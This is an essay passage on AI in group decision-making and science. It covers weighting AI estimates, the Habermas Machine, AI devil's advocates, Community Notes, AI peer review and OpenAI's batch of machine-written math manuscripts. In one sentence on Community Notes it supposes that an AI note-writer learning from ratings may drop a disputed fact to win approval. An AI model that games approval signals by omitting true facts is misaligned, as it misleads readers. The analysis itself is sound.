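Developers decide how a model answers, but the group using it decides when members consult it and how much weight to give its answers. The group's choices can matter as much as the quality of the answers.

### Judge first, then add the AI's estimate

In the panel of 100 described earlier, the average of the members' own estimates had an error variance of 1, which rose to 6.5 when every member first averaged her estimate with the AI's. If the members instead judge alone and the organiser adds the AI's estimate to the final average once, with its own weight, the error variance is 0.96. If the members also share an error of variance 10, the error variance is 11 without any AI, 9 when every member consults the AI first, and 7.6 when the organiser adds the AI's estimate at the end.

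If the AI's errors are independent of the panel's, the best weight is

AI's weight = panel's error variance / (panel's error variance + AI's error variance)

This gives the AI 1/26 of the total weight in the first case (about 4%, as much as four members combined) and 11/36 in the second (about 31%, as much as 44 members combined).

These figures assume the best weights, which nobody knows in advance. The group has to estimate them from how accurate the AI and the unaided members were on the same past questions with known answers. A rough estimate is often good enough. In the second case, any weight between 20% and 40% gives an error variance of about 8 or less. But if the AI gets more than twice its best weight, the panel would do better without it. For the panel with independent errors, that limit is about 8%, far below the 50% that members give the AI when they average its estimate equally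 with their own.

Timing alone doesn't change the result, since an organiser who adds the AI's answer at the end with half the weight also gets 6.5. Members should judge first so that the organiser can choose how much weight the AI's answer gets. Once each member has mixed that answer into their own judgment by an amount they can't recall, nobody can separate the two.

The best weight also falls if the AI repeats the members' mistakes. When its error correlates at 0.5 with the error that members share, the AI should get only 15%, and the variance is 10.5, hardly better than without it. (To calculate this, subtract the covariance of the two errors from the top of the fraction and twice the covariance from the bottom.)

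The rule works for estimates of a quantity, but many groups have to agree on a text or choose between options. They can use AI to draft, raise objections or summarise.

### Drafting common ground with the Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system that drafts statements for divided groups to endorse. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will come to agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. A round on one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, takes about 15 minutes.

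1. About five people each write a short opinion in private, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how she would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines these predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. Members rank those drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the winner.
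6. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and members vote again.

The voting rule prevents similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three members want a lower voting age and two don't. If only first choices counted, three nearly identical drafts supporting the change might get one vote each, and a draft against it would win with two.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a group member whom the researchers had trained and offered a bonus for winning. Members preferred the system's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs who had no chance to revise after criticism. The system's statements were about 20 words longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers adjusted for length.

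Groups also became less divided. In one set of groups, the share in which every member took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. Groups that preferred the human mediator's statement seem to have converged about as much as the others, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

The team replicated its main results with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments yet.

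None of these results shows that the groups came closer to the truth. The system doesn't check facts, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that it doesn't inform participants either. A group can therefore unanimously endorse a statement that rests on a shared mistake.

### Who disappears from the common statement

Tessler and colleagues checked whether the system ignored minorities. Where members disagreed, the minority made up 29% of the group on average, and the first statement gave the minority's opinions a weight of 0.29. After the round of criticism, that weight rose to 0.36. This is good evidence that the system didn't simply side with the majority, even though members' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

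But the researchers measured the weights along a single line from "agree" to "disagree". Someone who would lower the voting age only for local elections doesn't fit well on that line. The measure also can't show whether the statement kept an unusual reason for a common position. A group can check for missing reasons by giving each member the final statement beside her original opinion and asking which of her reasons it leaves out. In a third of the rounds in the experiments, participants said their own original text still expressed their view best.

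Some critics object to the goal of consensus. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* points out that the designers built the system to produce convergence and then treated convergence as success. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Alessandro Volpe argues that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, concludes that the design gives people a secondary role. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* summarises Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg's concern that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand how it works and think it is more objective than it is.

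Part of the team answered some of these points in a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They say that common ground can also take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". A group engaged in inquiry should ask for that form, because it keeps the open question visible. Using this form doesn't fully answer Palomo Hernández's criticism, since members still write to a machine instead of to one another and never have to defend a reason to the person who rejects it.

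The paper also acknowledges that people could misstate their opinions to influence the result, and that statements for very large groups might become short and bland. To address the second problem, it suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table and then combining the tables' statements in stages. Readers could inspect every stage, but some views could be lost early. If 100 people share a concern but sit one to a table, and each table's statement omits points that only one member made, their concern is lost before the second stage. Organisers can find such losses by searching the original opinions for points that recur across tables but appear in few of the statements.

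### An AI devil's advocate

A group that agrees too early may never hear what one of its members knows. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the group can find the right answer only if members share facts that each of them alone knows. Groups tend to spend their time discussing facts everyone already has.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates. For each candidate, every member saw four ratings that the whole group had and two that no other member had. Members chose privately, discussed the candidates in a text chat for at least five minutes, and then voted. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator followed the chat. It could summarise the discussion, encourage quiet members, or argue for another candidate when the group agreed quickly. The researchers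 did not give it the ratings or the answer.

All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of the groups without an AI facilitator and in 56.5% of those with one. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Most groups received more than one kind of help, so the experiment can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed.

The measure of success also leaves some doubt about what improved. A group succeeded only if it voted unanimously for the correct candidate, so a group with two correct votes failed. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may have come from persuading the last member rather than from finding the answer. Knowing what share of unanimous groups chose the wrong candidate would help distinguish between these explanations.

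Much of the private information still went unshared. Of the six private ratings of the best candidate, groups mentioned an average of 1.7 without AI and 2.3 when the AI wrote to the whole group. They mentioned 1.9 when it messaged members privately, but that small increase over groups without AI could be due to chance. Participants also preferred the shared facilitator, and some disliked that each member received different messages.

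An AI that raises objections can make it easier for people to disagree with their superiors. In interviews for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said an AI devil's advocate had made them feel less alone in holding a different opinion. But participants described its effect on decisions as subtle, and another junior member doubted it was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same.

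A devil's advocate also challenges groups that are right. Suppose 80 of 100 groups have agreed on the correct option, and an objection changes the minds of 30% of the wrong groups and 10% of the right ones. Six groups then switch to the correct option, while eight abandon it. An objection is therefore more useful if it asks for missing evidence than if it only argues the other side.

When an AI supplies objections, the member most at risk of being ignored is the one who really disagrees. Research on groups has long distinguished genuine from contrived dissent. Nobody has to believe a contrived objection, so the others can hear it politely and move on, and the chair can still say that the group considered the opposing case. The AI's objection may also be the most familiar one, while the member's comes from something she saw at work. To check whether genuine dissent is being lost, the group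 can compare the concerns that members wrote down before the meeting with the objections it discussed. If it discussed all the AI's objections but few of the members' own, the AI has displaced dissent instead of adding to it.

A simulated committee can't replace real dissenters either. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of AI agents reached more agreement than the human groups they were meant to reproduce. An organisation that tested a decision this way might wrongly conclude that nobody would object.

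### Summarising a public consultation

When thousands of people contribute, no organiser can ask each of them what a draft leaves out. Polis, an online consultation tool, lets people submit short statements and vote on one another's. It then groups participants who vote alike and shows where the groups agree and disagree. Polis uses people's actual votes, unlike the Habermas Machine's simulated election, but it captures little of their reasoning. A language model can read thousands of contributions in full and summarise people's reasons as well as their positions.

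Such summaries tend to represent unusual opinions less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and scored how well the summaries captured each opinion, from 0 to 1. Opinions from people who thought most Americans disagreed with them scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers divided the opinions at random instead, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002.

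The gaps are small but consistent. Their exact size is uncertain because the researchers trained a program to do the scoring, and its scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48. Developers have also released newer models since.

The study found a similar gap for opinions that software had identified as unusual, such as the argument that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. These overlapped by less than 10% with the opinions of self-described minorities. Someone can feel alone with a common opinion, or hold a rare one without realising it. An agency that checks only whether self-described minorities recognise themselves in a summary would therefore miss many of the rare arguments. It should also draw a sample of unusual contributions, have people look for each one in the summary, and compare the results with those for a random sample.

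*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a method for summarizing a consultation in several statements, each for a different part of the group. With 1,000 participants and five statements, the system looks for a statement that about 200 people strongly support, sets those people aside and repeats the process for the rest. A view that 200 people share then has a good chance of getting its own statement, but a view with 50 supporters may need a longer list of statements. A minister who receives all five statements can see a disagreement that a single summary might have hidden.

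### Choosing notes that opponents both accept

Community Notes, on the social network X, lets users add context to misleading posts. A note appears only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Suppose one camp has 150 raters and the other has 50. The first note is rated helpful by 90% of the large camp but only 20% of the small one, and the second by 60% of each. The first note would win a simple count by 145 votes to 120, but the second would do better under a rule that requires support from both camps.

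An AI system can write such notes, or merge competing ones, while people still rate them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues cite early evidence that a tool similar to the Habermas Machine can improve the notes. Readers could get corrections faster and on more posts, and the rating rule limits the influence of any one camp or a biased model.

The rule can also suppress the truth, because a correct note never appears if one camp refuses to accept it. An AI writer that learns from the ratings may drop the disputed fact to win approval. There may also be no note that addresses what people outside both camps know. An auditor can check for suppression by asking independent fact-checkers to grade a sample of rejected notes. If many are accurate, especially on the same few subjects, the sample would show which accurate information the rule keeps from being published.

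AI systems could also submit so many notes that human notes don't get enough ratings. Suppose a note needs 50 ratings for a decision and raters supply 10,000 a day, enough for 200 notes. If people write 200 notes, AI systems add 800, and raters spread their attention evenly, each note gets only ten ratings and none qualifies. X could avoid this by limiting the number of AI notes or reserving some ratings for human ones. The main measure of the problem is the share of human notes that get enough ratings for a decision.

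### A protocol for meetings

A committee can combine these safeguards in a procedure that adds perhaps half an hour to a meeting. It is worth the time mainly for decisions that are hard to reverse.

1. Before the meeting, each member privately writes down her judgment, how certain she is, her main reason, and one relevant fact that the others may not know. She does this without AI, and the secretary keeps the dated answers.
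2. Members may then consult AI, but the secretary assigns them different systems at random and leaves at least one member without any.
3. The meeting begins with the facts and reasons. Members state their conclusions later, and the chair speaks last.
4. An AI facilitator may summarise, encourage quiet members and ask what evidence is missing. The members' own written objections come before any that the AI supplies.
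5. Everyone privately writes a second judgment. If the question calls for an estimate, the secretary combines the members' first, unaided estimates with the AI's, using a weight that the group fixed in advance. The group treats the second judgments as a separate answer, because the AI has already influenced them. On questions of value, the AI gets no vote.
6. The record includes every dissent in the dissenter's own words, together with what would change her mind.
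7. The committee makes about one decision in five entirely without AI. It chooses these by lot, so that members can't reserve the easy ones.

Giving members different AI systems makes their judgments only somewhat more independent, since models often make the same mistakes. This is still useful because members who received different answers have a reason to ask why. A member who used no AI may also notice a mistake that all the systems share.

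Members' first judgments show how the group's views changed, but they can't replace decisions made without AI. Members who expect AI help may put less thought into their first answers, and they may also lose skills over time. Córdova and colleagues warn that groups could become less able to organise their own discussions, and Marchal and colleagues see a similar risk that individuals will lose skills.

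One committee will rarely make enough decisions to measure the difference in accuracy between those made with AI and those made without it. Detecting an improvement as large as the one in the hiring experiment takes about 65 of each. A board that decides twice a month and leaves AI out every fifth time would need more than 13 years, so organisations should pool results from many committees. In the meantime, each committee can count how many of the privately recorded facts came up in discussion and how many options it seriously considered. If those numbers fall from year to year in the meetings without AI, members are probably losing the habit of raising facts and considering options themselves, and the committee should hold more meetings without AI.

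## Applying the checks to scientific research

Scientists publish millions of papers a year, and some journals and conferences also publish the reviews, so researchers can check whether papers and reviews have become less varied. A single committee makes too few decisions to show how AI affects it.

### The argument that scientists may not notice a narrowing

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more and understand less. They sort the proposed uses into four roles. An "Oracle" digests the literature and suggests hypotheses, a "Surrogate" supplies simulated data or participants, a "Quant" analyses datasets too large for people, and an "Arbiter" reviews papers. Scientists may trust AI too much in each role because it is meant to overcome limited human time or human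 bias, and this trust can lead to three illusions of understanding.

- Explanatory depth: a scientist whose program predicts an illness with 97% accuracy thinks she understands the illness, although the program may reveal nothing about its cause.
- Exploratory breadth: scientists think they are exploring all testable hypotheses, when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.
- Objectivity: scientists think a tool has no viewpoint, or represents every viewpoint, although it carries those of its developers and training data.

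The evidence is best for the first illusion. In several experiments, people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew themselves. For the illusion of exploratory breadth, Messeri and Crockett rely partly on a precedent. When social scientists moved their studies online, they came to use questionnaires more than observations of behaviour, because questionnaires are easier to put online.

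The claim about breadth is that the range of hypotheses shrinks and that scientists don't notice. Publication records can test only the first part. Testing the second would require asking scientists how wide a range of hypotheses they think their field is exploring, and comparing their answers with those records.

Most of the replies are indirect. The economist Joshua Gans concludes from a mathematical model that AI can either promote or inhibit ambitious research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises his work as showing that AI of limited or moderate power makes it easier to work close to what is already known, so scientists do more incremental research. Only sufficiently capable AI leads them to more novel work. If he is right, a narrowing that researchers measured with older tools could reverse.

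*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers that used AI scored higher on measures of novelty and received more citations. This doesn't refute Messeri and Crockett, because papers can be individually novel and still grow more alike as a group, as the AI-assisted short stories did.

### How Hao and colleagues measured the breadth of research

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of the first part in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, leaving out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods.

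To find papers that used AI, the researchers trained a language model on titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. Experts then labelled a sample without seeing the model's classifications. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of AI papers it found with the share of its selections that were correct, was 0.875 out of 1. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the period predates chatbots, so the typical AI paper used something like an image classifier. If a scientist asked a chatbot to draft her introduction and didn't mention it in the abstract, her paper would not count as an AI paper.

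The measure of breadth works as follows.

1. A second model computes an embedding for each paper, which places papers on similar subjects close together.
2. The researchers draw 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from one discipline.
3. For each set, they find the centre and measure the distance to the farthest paper. They call this distance the "knowledge extent".
4. They repeat the draw 1,000 times and compare the medians.

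The AI papers' knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller overall, and smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 sub-fields. One unusual paper can determine the distance in any single draw, but a second measure showed that the AI papers were also spread less evenly over the subject matter.

The figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it, so it doesn't establish the abstract's claim that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study. Adding AI papers to a field can't remove the topics that other papers cover. The range shrinks only if scientists who would have worked on other topics move to ones that suit AI, and the comparison doesn't show how many did.

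Papers that share a method may also resemble one another because their abstracts describe that method. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) partly answers this objection. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most common topics was 20 percentage points higher among AI-based papers than among other papers. Papers that reported non-AI methods were about as varied as papers that reported no method. But "non-AI methods" covers many techniques, and comparing AI-based papers with papers that used one popular technique would be a harder test.

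### Who gains, and whether AI is the cause

Hao and colleagues report that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years sooner. Part of that gap is probably there because the career analysis counts anyone with at least one AI paper as an AI user. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, a scientist with 50 papers would have a 39% chance of being counted as a user and a scientist with five papers a 5% chance, even if AI helped neither.

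A better comparison is between 11,019 scientists who first used AI in their third year and 1,926 who never used it but had similar citation counts up to then. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24% more citations a year. In a similar comparison of productivity, AI users published about 10% more papers. These gains are valuable to a scientist but far smaller than the headline figures. The groups may also have differed in funding, mentors or ambition, and the researchers concede that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

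The evidence that AI causes the loss of breadth is weaker, because it includes no comparison of this kind. The researchers looked for reasons why AI use clusters. AI use in a topic was almost unrelated to the topic's earlier impact or funding, but it was correlated with the availability of data, at 0.24 in the early period and 0.43 in the era of large models. They measured availability by how often titles and abstracts contain words such as "data" and "dataset". AI papers probably use those words often anyway, which could account for some of the correlation.

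They also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They call these groups of AI-citing papers "lonely crowds". The 22% difference may matter more than the 4.63%, because Chang's benefits of interaction depend on researchers using and criticising one another's work.

They found that, across 252 sub-fields, breadth had almost no correlation with citations or with a measure of how far papers displace earlier work. They take this to mean that variety does no harm, but it also means that narrower sub-fields did no worse by these measures, which complicates the policy lesson.

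### Whether science as a whole has narrowed since ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the words and technical terms in 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025 to test whether papers in general have grown more alike. Variety in physics and mathematics hardly changed. Computer science papers grew steadily more alike, but this trend began long before 2022, as researchers gathered around deep learning, and it has slowed slightly since 2021.

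In the health and life sciences, papers seemed to converge much faster after 2022, mostly because more journals had begun to include standard text about licences, open data and authors' contributions. When researchers removed 105 stock terms, most of the apparent drop in variety disappeared. Anyone who measures variety in scientific papers should make the same correction.

Language models have clearly changed the wording of scientific writing, though they may have changed its ideas less. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022, 199 became significantly less frequent, and 71, including "delve", rose in frequency and then fell.

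These findings are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues, because a small set of narrow papers hardly affects the average. The measure of variety is also insensitive, because two random papers share so little vocabulary that their distance is always close to the maximum. It can miss a shared method when two papers study different diseases and have few words in common.

### Reviewers who raise the same problems

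Peer review needs readers who notice different faults. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, a detector labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews for 2026 as AI-generated, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026).

AI reviews of scientific papers can be good. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on whether its criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human had. The AI reviewers also made mistakes that people didn't, such as misjudging the conventions of a sub-field.

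Two AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of cases, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. The researchers limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms, which may have pushed them towards the same obvious ones. Even so, adding one AI review to three human ones probably contributes something, while replacing all three human reviews with AI ones would remove much of what makes a panel useful.

In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) looked for the same effect in real reviews submitted to conferences and journals. A language model listed the problems each review raised and matched them across reviews of the same paper. Overlap is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list, so if one review lists five problems, another lists eight, and they share one, their overlap is 20%. Average overlap at ICLR rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 conference.

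Three reviews together listed 19.0 distinct problems, down from 19.9, although each review listed as many problems as before. The third review added 5.46 new problems instead of 6.12, about 11% fewer. Greater thoroughness therefore doesn't explain the increased overlap. More thorough reviewers would overlap more, since two people who each find most of a paper's faults must find many of the same ones, but their reviews together would also list more problems.

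AI use explains part of the change. In 2026 and 2027, two reviews that a detector flagged as AI text overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Having a model polish old human reviews raised their overlap by only half a point, so similar wording can't account for the gap. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have asked a chatbot to find problems in the paper and then written them up themselves.

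The evidence comes from one preprint, which states that AI models wrote all its code and text. When three other models repeated the matching on a sample, their estimates of the level of overlap differed, but all showed a rise. The most useful next test would be to check the matching against human judgments, which nobody has done.

Independence among human reviewers also has a drawback, because their verdicts can be inconsistent. In experiments at the NeurIPS conference in 2014 and 2021, two committees reviewed the same submissions, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An editor should therefore want varied criticisms but more consistent verdicts. AI reviewers don't reliably provide consistent verdicts either. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully AI-generated reviews compress ratings into a narrower range, so the scores distinguish good papers from bad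 ones less well. When people used AI only as an aid, their ratings retained some ability to tell them apart.

### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results, which the company selected after giving the model about 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among them a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. The average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

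Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If each group has one main result, roughly 216 have none. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays a company statement that about half of the results came out without full verification. The two figures need not conflict, since people can verify a proof without Lean. Readers can't tell from either figure whether a particular famous claim has been checked, so they have to look up each result.

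Lean checks only whether a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, so a proof about prime numbers would pass even if the statement were worthless because no prime meets its condition. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing solutions that the person who maintains the problem list had missed.

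The first corrections came within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, one with a sign error and two that depended on it, and revised 14 more. OpenAI says its own audit found the faults. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but the overall error rate is unknown because nobody had yet checked most of the rest.

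Early complaints from outside mathematicians were largely about volume and readability. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and would have rejected it as an editor. An independent advisory group OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the findings. Another group, the Association for Human Mathematics, called on mathematicians to stop working with the company.

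If two referees each spent 40 hours on each of the 216 results without a Lean proof, they would need 17,280 hours in total, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. Major results often take months or years to check, so the true figure could be much higher. Those hours would come from specialists who might otherwise do research or review colleagues' papers. Marchal and colleagues worry that human review of AI agents' work could become obsolete, which could happen if referees can't keep up.

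### Four checks for a funder or journal

A journal should check the independence of its reviewers first, because it chooses them and can see results within one round of reviews. For a sample of papers, it can count the distinct problems raised across all the reviews, and how many of those the last review added. It can then compare both numbers with the previous year's at the same stage of review. It should not use an AI-text detector to punish individual reviewers, because the detector in Gusev's study flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished.

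In 2026 ICML, another machine-learning conference, tested one remedy in a randomised trial. It assigned papers and reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited use. Gusev reports that the permissive policy made reviews 5.5–7% longer and left scores and decisions almost unchanged. The trial doesn't show whether reviewers raised the same problems, because two reviews can give the same score for different reasons. A ban is also hard to enforce. An easier option is to have reviewers submit their own criticisms first and then give the editor a single, labelled AI review. The ratings by the 45 scientists support this design, but a journal should test it on half its papers before adopting it.

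A funder should first check the spread of topics, in applications as well as awards. If applications are varied but awards aren't, its panels are narrowing the range. If applications have already narrowed, scientists are responding to something earlier, such as where data are easy to get. The samples should be the same size each year and free of stock text. *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, the UChicago Data Science Institute's account of the Hao study, recommends incentives for research in areas with little data and for gathering new data. A funder could test these proposals by offering extra data-collection grants in a random half of its neglected topics and counting new lines of work five years later.

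Research topics can stay varied while methods become uniform. A hundred teams might study a hundred diseases with the same kind of image classifier, and all of them would miss whatever it can't detect. For each major question, the funder should list the methods in use and check that somebody is still collecting evidence with each serious alternative, because the benefits of transient diversity depend on it. *When AI Meets Science* found that AI-based work relies more heavily on existing frameworks of analysis, so the check is most urgent where AI use is highest. Evidence about remedies is scarcest for this problem, but if the example of the ten chemists is a guide, a few grants may bring most of the benefit.

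Finally, a journal must be able to trace the evidence for each main claim. For AI-produced work, authors should state how many problems they tried, which results depend on which, and what a person or a program has checked. OpenAI published the number of problems and keeps earlier versions of corrected papers, but it withheld the prompts, according to International Business Times. Because OpenAI knew which manuscripts shared an argument, it could withdraw all three together. Without such a record, the two dependent papers could have stayed in circulation and seemed to support the same mistake independently.

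Even when work is traceable, someone has to read it. A journal that receives more submissions than its referees can review could require AI-produced proofs to come with a version in Lean and a readable explanation from a named mathematician who will answer questions about it. Referees could then focus on whether the formal statement matches the original question, whether the result is new, and what others can learn from it.
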